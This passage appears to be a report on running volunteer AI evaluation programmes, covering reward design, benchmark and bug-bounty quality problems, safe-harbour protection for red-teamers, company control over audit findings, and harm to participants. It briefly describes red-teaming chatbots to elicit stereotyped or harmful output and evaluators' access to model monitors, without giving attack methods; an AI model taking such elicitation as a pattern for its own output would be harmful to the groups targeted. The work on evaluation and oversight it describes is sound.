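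These experiments can't show whether credit improves AI audits. Encyclopedia edits are public and easy to undo, and editors rarely hope to get a job with the subject of their article. The refereeing trials are closer to auditing, but their reviewers spent a few hours on a paper, knew the rules of their field, and had no secrecy agreement with the authors.

Most programmes are also too small to test whether recognition improves retention. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 42%, an organiser would need about 760 volunteers in each group, far more than any audit has. Quality might be easier to study if several programmes worked together. They could plant the same errors in their review material, randomly choose whose names would appear on the published report, and compare how many errors each group caught and how plainly they described them.

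## How rewards can lower the quality of reviews, and how to prevent it

A reward scheme has to count something, and the things that are easy to count, such as finished reviews and reported flaws, are only part of what makes an evaluator's work useful. *Quality displacement* happens when people shift their effort from what makes a review good to what earns the reward. Unlike crowding out, it can happen even when people work as hard as before, or harder.

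### Why effort follows the count

The standard account is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). They consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to test scores. Opponents of such plans expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect pupils' curiosity and writing.

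Suppose a programme gives evaluators one credit for each finished review. An evaluator has ten hours, and each system she could review has ten flaws.

| How she spends ten hours | Reviews | Flaws found in each | Total flaws found | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours per review | 5 | 2 of 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Five hours per review | 2 | 6 of 10 | 12 | 2 |

She earns more than twice the credit by doing quick reviews, but she finds fewer flaws. Readers will also think of all five systems as reviewed, although each still has eight flaws. The flaws she finds are probably obvious ones that somebody else might have noticed anyway.

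Quick reviews aren't always worse, though. If a two-hour review found 25% of the flaws instead of 20%, five such reviews would together find 12.5 flaws on average, slightly more than the two long reviews. A programme can't tell which approach is better unless it knows how many flaws its reviewers miss.

The model also gives a rule for how large a reward should be. If we ignore the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, the best reward for a little more counted work is:

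B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of an extra unit of counted work, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit of uncounted work. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of uncounted work she drops for each extra unit of counted work. Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If she drops half a unit, the best reward is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If she drops 0.8 of a unit, the formula gives 3 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the programme should offer no reward, even if it can measure the counted work perfectly.

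The ratio can also be negative, when one kind of work makes the other easier. A programme should then reward the counted work more generously. Keeping a log of every test probably has this effect, because an evaluator with a good log can see what she hasn't tried. Credit for logs should therefore be safer than credit for the number of reviews.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy a certain amount of work without incentives, and that up to this limit they don't mind how they divide their time. This describes many volunteers rather well. Someone who reviews risk reports because she likes it will probably spend her evening on whichever chapter the lead suggests. If only one chapter earns a credit, she has a reason to choose it even when the lead suggests another.

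One solution is to split the job. In the model, the employer does best by giving one person the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another person the rest. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) likewise finds that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from gaming the reward system, though they have less need to when moral standards motivate the workers. An AI programme could pay one group of evaluators bounties for reproducible jailbreaks, and have another group judge whether the arguments in risk reports are sound, with no reward per item.

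### Prizes for questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The organizers offered co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Contributors first tested their questions on several leading models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, all of whom had graduate degrees. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, each with a score from 0 to 5 and suggestions for the contributor. In the second round, the organisers and the best first-round reviewers chose the final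 set.

Many of the questions would take a specialist hours to solve, but the organisers estimated that reviewing each one would take three to five minutes. They didn't expect reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take longer than five. Reviewers who doubted an answer could mark the question "unsure".

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used independent experts and its own AI agent for searching scientific papers to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology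 answers are wrong*.

Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had audited two samples of 300 questions, revising or removing suspect questions between the audits, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, rising to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, a rule they think is close to FutureHouse's method. They added that a literature search can't confirm some answers because they came from contributors' own experiments.

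The reply is partly reasonable, because a second expert sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. But 18% is still a large share of answers, and the lower figures also come from a process that let contributors defend their own questions, which they had an interest in doing.

The organisers have tried to correct the set since releasing it. They offered a bounty for reports of errors, had students at leading American universities solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

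Weak checking probably did more of the damage than the prizes. The test for difficulty lets wrong answers through, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail if the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong answer attached through honest mistakes, and that all of them passed. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers:

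3,500 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 0.27

The 5% is invented, and some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question. But the calculation shows that a set of questions could contain many errors even if no contributor did careless work for money. The prizes and co-authorship may have added to the errors, since they rewarded contributors for getting a question accepted and gave them little extra reason to check it. Nobody collected a comparison set without rewards, so we can't tell how much the rewards contributed. AI-written questions seem a less likely cause, though a model would also fail to answer a nonsensical question.

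Better checking would have been expensive. If an expert needed two hours per question at $100 an hour, solving all 2,500 independently would have cost $500,000, the same as the entire prize pool. An AI safety programme that plans to spend its whole budget on rewards should probably keep half for checking.

### curl's bug bounty

Bug bounties reward people for verified flaws, so in theory they avoid this problem. But someone has to check every report, and an invalid one takes much less effort to send than to check. Duplicates are also a problem, because most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, and the second may have done equally good work without being paid.

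The best-known recent case is curl, free data-transfer software that many other programs rely on. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project launched its bounty in April 2019. For years the bounty was fairly good value. CoClaw, a website that traced the episode through Stenberg's posts, reports that curl paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,200 each.

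Then AI tools made it easy to write a long, plausible report about a flaw that didn't exist. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed offenders publicly, which helped a little.

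The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". LWN quotes Stenberg's complaint that many reporters inflated minor findings into critical ones and rarely helped to improve the software.

In March curl returned to HackerOne, this time without offering money. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had disappeared, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, between 15% and 16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, a return to the earlier level, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI assistance.

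The damage seems to have come from the combination of a cash prize and AI tools that made submitting a report very easy. AI text clearly wasn't harmful in itself, since it was more common after the quality recovered. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that even before the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

But AI tools were also improving quickly at the time. In a poll that Stenberg ran, people from dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend. Those projects hadn't all just cancelled a bounty, so better tools must explain much of the recovery. Curl's maintainers did check the reports, which exhausted them, so weak checking wasn't the cause.

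That workload depends heavily on the confirmation rate. If each report takes two hours to assess, the maintainers spend about 13 hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports are real, and 40 hours when 5% are.

Good reports can also overwhelm a small team. *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), by the software company Pinggy, reports that the seven maintainers accepted no security reports from 1 July to 3 August so they could rest. It also gives a confirmation rate below 5%, which doesn't fit the spring figure and may describe 2025. An AI evaluation programme with a public reporting form should estimate beforehand how many reports its staff can read in a week, and decide what happens when more arrive.

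### An experiment on paying reviewers

*Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* (Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács, 2013) tested rewards in a laboratory game with 136 students in Italy. In each round, an "editor" received 10 units of money and chose how many to send to an "author". The experimenters tripled that amount, and the author decided how much to return. A "reviewer" rated the author's behaviour in an earlier round as negative, neutral or positive. The editor saw this rating before deciding how much to send.

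The students played 30 rounds with changing partners. One group played without reviewers, and the other groups differed only in how the reviewers were rewarded. The cooperation index in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when editors send everything and both players end up with the same amount.

| Reviewer's reward | Editor sent | Author returned | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|
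| No reviewer | 3.22 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 5.07 | 6.87 | 0.63 |
| A fixed 10 units | 3.61 | 3.75 | 0.54 |
| The same as the editor earned | 5.21 | 6.42 | 0.60 |
| The same as the author earned | 4.50 | 4.75 | 0.58 |

Unpaid reviewers had higher standards. They gave a positive rating to authors who returned about a third of what they had, while reviewers who received a fixed payment or a share in the author's success accepted a quarter or less. Reviewers paid in line with editors did well at first, but cooperation in their group later fell, while it rose in the unpaid group.

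The reward is the most likely cause here, because nobody checked the reviewers in any group and there was no AI text. However, Squazzoni and colleagues' tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat each student as independent. Each type of reward had a single group of 27 students who kept meeting each other, so a few unusually generous people could have influenced the rest of their group. The fixed payment was also only 25 euro cents a round, so it may have had the same effect as the tiny payments in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments.

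The journal trials, which found no fall in quality, remain the better guide to the effects of flat fees. The finding that reviewers gave lenient ratings when they shared in the author's earnings is more relevant to AI audits, because an evaluator who hopes to publish with the company or work there has a similar stake in its success.

Squazzoni and colleagues object only to material rewards. They suggest giving symbolic awards, printing reviewers' names in the published article, and offering excellent reviewers seats on editorial boards, though they tested none of these. EASE's *Peer review as a cooperation dilemma* (2018) describes a later computer model by Squazzoni, Bravo and two colleagues, in which competing scientists could cooperate as reviewers only with better rewards for reviewing.

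### Measuring whether reviews are any good

A programme needs a measure that reviewers can't easily improve without doing better work. Counting reviews won't detect a loss of quality, since the count goes up when reviewers trade quality for quantity.

The most direct way to measure review quality is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Organisers can use the same errors they use to test applicants to track the whole programme over time. Suppose they plant two errors in the material for each of 40 reviews, and reviewers catch 40 of the 80. The detection rate is 50%, give or take about 11 percentage points. If it fell to 35% in the 40 reviews after the programme introduced credits, the drop would be just about too large to attribute to chance.

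The organisers should then multiply the detection rate by the number of reviews. If credits raised the number from 40 to 60 while detection fell from 50% to 30%, the programme would be finding fewer flaws despite all the extra activity:

40 × 0.5 = 20

60 × 0.3 = 18

Organisers can only plant the kinds of flaws they think of, and those may be easier to spot than real ones. They can change a number in a risk report in a minute, but planting a hidden fault in a model requires the company's help and a lot of computing. Reviewers may also start looking for planted flaws. It helps to vary the flaws and to keep counting false alarms.

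Agreement between reviewers measures something else, namely whether a second person would have reached the same judgement. Statisticians often correct for agreement by chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two reviewers each examine the same 100 claims in a risk report. Both accept 80 and both reject 10, and on the other 10 they disagree, with each rejecting five that the other accepts. They agree on 90%. Each rejects 15 claims altogether, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%. Kappa is therefore:

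(0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. A low value suggests the rules are vague or somebody is guessing. A high value doesn't prove the reviews are good, because two hurried reviewers may both notice the obvious errors and miss everything else. Agreement could rise while quality falls, so it makes sense to also test whether reviewers catch planted flaws.

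### Safeguards and what they cost

A hypothetical programme runs 40 reviews a year, each taking a volunteer five hours, and these reviews report 60 findings in total. The hours below are rough guesses at how much time each safeguard would add to the 200 hours of reviewing.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for verified findings | Invented or inflated flaws | 30, at half an hour per finding |
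| Credit for well-documented null results | Avoiding tasks that may turn up nothing | 10, at 15 minutes per review |
| Second review of a random 10% | Skimming | 20 |
| Limits on submissions | Floods of reports | 1 |
| Ratings by people who use the reviews | Reviews that are correct but useless | 7, at ten minutes per review |
| Awards announced after the work | Working towards the award | 3 |

The total is 71 hours, more than a third of the time volunteers spend reviewing. Few programmes will want all six from the start.

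An evaluator should get credit only after somebody else has reproduced her finding or confirmed it in the documents. This delays the credit, sometimes by weeks, and favours flaws that are easy to demonstrate. The credit should also depend on how serious the flaw is, or people will send in many trivial ones, such as spelling mistakes.

If evaluators get credit only for finding flaws, one who tests carefully and finds nothing gets none. Suppose she can choose between a new safeguard with a 10% chance of a flaw and an old one with a 60% chance. She will pick the old one, even if the programme badly needs to know whether the new one works. Giving credit for null results fixes this, but they are the easiest results to fake. She should get that credit only if she submits a log of what she tried, detailed enough for somebody to repeat a few of the tests.

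A random second review discourages faking, especially if everyone knows about it beforehand. The second reviewer should be one of the programme's best and should work independently. How often this catches people depends on how much they do. If the programme repeats 10% of reviews and always recognises skimming, someone who skims ten reviews has a 65% chance of being caught:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

For someone who does only three reviews, the chance is 27%. Most volunteers do only a few, so the programme should repeat everyone's first review and a random sample of later ones. With many newcomers, this will take more than the 20 hours in the table.

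Limits on unverified reports are easy to impose, but they depend on knowing who people are. Stenberg's bans failed because anyone could open another account. A programme that has screened its volunteers doesn't have this problem. It could let each volunteer have two unverified reports waiting at a time, and more once their earlier reports have been confirmed. Urgent reports, such as those describing a way around a safeguard against weapons, should be exempt. The programme might misjudge which reports are urgent, particularly if volunteers learn to call everything critical.

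Ratings should come from people who had to use the review, such as the lead who wrote the final report or a regulator who read it. "Did this change anything you did or wrote?" is a better question than "How good was it?", which rewards politeness. The company under audit shouldn't give ratings that affect an evaluator's credit. Useful ratings also arrive late, because a warning may not matter until months after the review.

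Awards are the easiest reward to protect from gaming, because volunteers can't work towards criteria they don't know until the work is finished. But an unannounced award can't motivate anyone beforehand, and volunteers may suspect favouritism when they hear who won. A small panel with no stake in the result should choose the winners and publish its reasons. It should also vary its criteria, so that one year it could honour a review that changed a decision, and the next a careful test that found nothing wrong.

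## Keeping evaluators: feedback, legal protection and care

Matching tasks to motives, limiting the workload, thanking newcomers and designing awards well all help to keep evaluators, but a programme that does these things can still lose people who never hear what happened to their last report. Evaluators may also leave because they fear losing an account or a future job, because a company controls what they can say, or because the material upsets them.

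### Silence after a report

Bug hunters struggle most with the managers who grade their reports and decide on payment. They told Akgul and colleagues about slow or missing replies, disputes over how serious a flaw was, and poor mediation when they objected. These complaints are closely linked to leaving. The researchers asked separately why hunters quit a bounty programme and what they found hard about the work, then merged the two lists because the answers overlapped so much.

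Bug hunters' income depends on how their reports are graded, so volunteers may mind a low grade less than bug hunters do. But volunteers probably mind getting no reply more, since a reply may be all they get for their work.

People who test AI models describe similar problems. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, write that researchers without connections at a company may never hear back when they apply to its access programme. They add that companies vary dramatically in how likely they are to respond to a reported flaw. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common these problems are.

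A programme can avoid much of this by promising volunteers a date for each step in handling their reports. The table gives example dates for a report submitted on Monday 1 March 2027. The intervals are a matter of judgement. Urgent reports, such as one describing a way around a safeguard against weapons, should reach the company the same day.

| Date | Step | What the volunteer hears |
|---|---|---|
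| 3 March | Receipt | Who is reading her report, and when they will decide |
| 15 March | Decision | Whether the programme accepts the finding, how serious it is, and why |
| 12 April | Fix | The company's date for a fix, or its reason for not making one |
| 31 May | Report back | What changed, whether anyone retested it, and how the final report used her work |

The company controls the fix, so the programme can only promise volunteers updates on it. If the company hasn't replied by 12 April, the lead should tell the volunteer. For a programme with 40 reviews a year, sending four messages per review, at ten minutes each, would take about 27 hours a year.

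When the team rejects a submission, it should give the volunteer a reason she can act on, such as "we couldn't reproduce this on the June version, so please send the full prompt," rather than just "not accepted." If she disagrees with the decision, somebody who wasn't involved in it should review it within two weeks. The team should also tell volunteers whose careful tests found nothing wrong what it did with that result.

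A company may not want volunteers to know whether it has fixed a flaw, and an NDA can stop the programme from telling them. The programme should agree with the company beforehand that it can at least tell volunteers "fixed", "not fixed" or "we don't know".

### Legal protection for testing public models

A volunteer who tests a public chatbot may break the company's terms of service, which generally forbid the prompts red teamers use to elicit harmful output. The company could close her account or even sue her. Losing the account could be serious if she also needs it for her research or her job. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Marcus and Southen on researchers who lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Southen is also one of Longpre's co-authors.

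Fear of this can influence what people test and report. Longpre and colleagues think researchers may choose milder attacks, test with text instead of more provocative images, or share a sensitive finding only with close contacts. The most serious flaws could therefore get less attention than minor ones.

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, provided the researcher follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account for such research. Good faith roughly means testing to find or fix flaws, taking care to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve safety. The US Department of Justice wrote this definition for security research, and Longpre and colleagues extended it to any unwanted behaviour by an AI system.

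Longpre and colleagues would base legal protection on what a person had done, so a criminal who claimed to be a researcher but ignored the disclosure rules would gain nothing. It is harder to tell researchers from criminals while testing is going on. For that stage, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise researchers' accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. A volunteer programme based at a university could ask to authorise accounts for its own members.

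Some companies had partly met the proposal by March 2024, according to a post by eight of the proposal's authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. OpenAI had seen an early draft and extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks by people who disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Where other companies offered legal protection, it covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

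Some terms have changed since then. For example, the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 exempt noncommercial research on released models from their confidentiality rules, but this doesn't guarantee that a researcher's account will stay open. Before sending volunteers to test a product, an organiser should read its current terms and keep a dated copy.

Even a full safe harbour would leave gaps. The proposal covers released systems, so someone who tests an unreleased model depends on her contract for protection. A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor or another firm whose systems a test affects. In the United States, the main legal risks come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking, and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that restricts breaking digital locks. The proposal excludes research that is already illegal. It also does nothing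 for an evaluator who worries that a harsh report will count against her when she applies for a job.

A programme can reduce the risk by getting written permission from the company that names the model, dates, accounts and kinds of prompt. It should give volunteers separate accounts for testing, so that a suspension doesn't affect their other work. It should also tell them who would pay for a lawyer, or that nobody would. Organisers shouldn't wait for volunteers to ask about legal protection, because the bug hunters rated it fairly highly but few mentioned it unprompted.

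### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators who work with a company also need its staff to be willing to talk to them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

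Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

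Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and that its IT department hadn't removed it when she asked.

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what they had described in their open letter. It denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said they had broken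 its policies more than once, and that the mishandling wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI hasn't said what the three did, perhaps because it usually keeps employment matters private or because the details would weaken its case. The three have an interest in their own version, and they may not know everything the investigation found. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's track record. He accepts that the company could have good reasons it can't easily share.

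The three worried in their letter that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That didn't happen, and METR was among the evaluators that signed with OpenAI in November. The letter also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it is plausible whichever account is true, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe.

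Evaluators learn less when staff are afraid. An engineer who feels safe might mention that a set of records leaves out failed training runs, which an outsider could take weeks to discover. If she is nervous, she will answer only the question she was asked or pass it to a lawyer, and the evaluator may then reach a confident conclusion without knowing that the records are incomplete.

The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". Mowshowitz thinks these rules will be an important early test of the company's intentions. Before it starts, a volunteer programme should ask for similar rules on which employees volunteers may contact and what they may discuss, and for a written promise that the company won't punish anyone who follows the rules. Volunteers should use the agreed channels even if they have a friend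 on the team, because an informal chat could get the friend fired. Naming two contacts also helps, in case one leaves.

### Control over the findings

Evaluators may decide the work isn't worth doing if they can't publish their findings, and they have even more reason to stop if the company can change their reports without readers knowing. The artists who leaked access to Sora in 2024 had complained about OpenAI's control over what they could share. Evaluators need to know whether they can publish, object to redactions, and tell readers what they couldn't examine.

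Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers feedback, legal protection and care. Six Apollo researchers are in a very different position from a volunteer with a free evening, but a programme can adapt the terms. The right-hand column below gives untested suggestions.

| Right | Apollo's terms with OpenAI | A version for volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| To publish | Two reports; a finding from a staff conversation needs OpenAI's attestation or independent support | She may publish when the programme's report appears, or after a fixed date |
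| To object to a redaction | OpenAI can't request one just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | The company gives a reason within two weeks; the programme can say publicly that it disagrees |
| To state what she couldn't examine | Apollo's reports include the questions it was unable to assess | The company can't edit the list, except to remove confidential details |

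The right to state what she couldn't examine seems the most important of the three, since readers would otherwise take her silence about a topic to mean she found no problems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it was essential to the arrangement that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It matters because OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds, and Apollo may be unable to judge how important the missing material was.

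Evaluators can sometimes disclose these conditions even when the company has to approve the report. In its write-up on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve it and listed the access METR had received, including a version of the model without the usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning.

A public dispute soon followed at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI wasn't providing the promised access. He said the company had taken the full scope of the assessment to mean just one part of a model's training.

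Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who was right. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, thought Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

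If so, Apollo could at least tell readers why, but it would still lack the evidence. Speaking out can also strain the relationship. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation teams, so anyone who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. An organisation can cope with this better than a student, so a volunteer programme should make such objections in its own name.

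### Harm from the material

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people in South Korea tried to make chatbots produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves. All 20 had attended universities outside Seoul, which some Koreans call *jibangdae*, a derogatory term implying that their students are less able. People with direct experience of a stereotype can recognise subtle versions that others miss, but the work requires them to read insults about their own group.

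After a 20-minute introduction, each participant spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. They completed questionnaires before and after this task, then had a break, an interview and a debriefing. They received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

Participants judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful. Many drew on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, asked the chatbot to imagine a parent mocking a tutor's university after an interview.

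| Measure | After the task | Size of change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stigmatised | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | |

Cohen's d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, a value of 1.08 would mean distress rose for about 86% of people. The fall in group esteem is less certain because it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

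Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short. Organisers therefore shouldn't assume that a volunteer who wants to continue is coping well.

Kim and colleagues report that the work also gave participants a stronger sense of agency and empowerment, because they saw themselves as protecting others from harmful AI. This evidence is less direct than the evidence of distress. It comes from what participants said about the experience, and their positive feelings didn't rise on the questionnaire, though a general mood scale could easily miss a sense of purpose.

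The study had no comparison group, so tiredness, or answering questions about stigma twice, could explain some of the change. It also can't show how long the effects lasted. Participants could ask for free counselling during the following week, and none reported sustained distress. But the researchers had screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and excluded seven, so reactions might be worse in a programme without such screening.

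Kim and colleagues used their recruitment advert to warn people about the offensive content, and asked for consent again before each session. A volunteer programme could do the same. A programme that covers several kinds of harm should get consent for each topic separately. For example, a volunteer might agree to read racist abuse but refuse descriptions of violence against children, and she shouldn't have to explain why. Organisers also shouldn't assume that a member of a stigmatised group wants to test for prejudice against it.

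A newcomer's exposure should be short at first, probably no more than one 45-minute session before a proper break, because distress rose clearly even in that time. Frustration may add to the strain, since participants who found the task more frustrating also had larger increases in negative feelings. They asked for more relevant examples of attacks, which might make the task less frustrating.

Researchers with training in counselling watched for signs of distress and could end the session. Few volunteer programmes could provide this monitoring for everyone, but an organiser can check in with evaluators after each session and offer free counselling.

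Participants could stop at any time and still receive full payment, and one finished ten minutes early. Volunteers have no payment to lose, but they may worry that stopping early will lose them credit or their next invitation, so the programme should promise that they will keep both.

All the participants had the same safeguards, so the study can't show which ones helped, only that distress can rise even with all of them in place. Programmes should therefore consider whether a person needs to read the most upsetting material at all.

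### Measuring retention

Yearly retention is the share of people in a programme at the start of a year who are still active at the end. Volunteers often stop replying without resigning, so the programme has to define "active", for example as completing at least one assignment in the past 12 months. It should count people separately if it never offered them any work.

Suppose a programme wants to keep a pool of 50 volunteers, and screening and training each new one takes 15 hours of staff time. These figures are illustrative, and a programme should use its own.

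| Yearly retention | Replacements needed each year | Hours of screening and training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 300 |
| 80% | 10 | 150 |

Raising retention from 60% to 80% would save 150 hours a year, or three hours for each of the 50 volunteers. If better feedback and care achieved that increase, they would save more time than they took as long as they required less than three hours per volunteer each year. Experienced evaluators may also do better work, which this calculation leaves out.

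One year's retention rate is only a rough guide. With 50 people, an observed rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a rise to 70% the next year could easily be chance. The overall rate also may not show which volunteers are leaving. If a pool has 25 newcomers and 25 experienced volunteers, retention would be 60% even if every experienced volunteer stayed and 20 newcomers left. That programme should look at its briefing and first assignments before it spends money on rewards for long service.

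Organisers can ask each person who leaves one short question, such as "What would have made you do another review?" Some won't answer and others will politely say they were busy, so the programme's records can also help. If most people who left had waited over a month for a decision on their last report, slow replies are a likely cause.

Some turnover is healthy. A student may leave for a paid job in evaluation, and an expert may find that her knowledge no longer fits the latest models. New people can also notice flaws that a settled group no longer looks for, and they may have fewer friends at the audited company. Some volunteers do poor work, and a programme that keeps them all will produce weak audits despite its high retention.

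A programme should record why people leave as well as how many. Suppose 20 people left a pool of 50. Eight found jobs in the field, four reached the end of an agreed term, and eight gave up after waiting weeks for a reply. Faster replies might have kept those last eight and raised retention from 60% to 76%. The other 12 departures may be no cause for concern.
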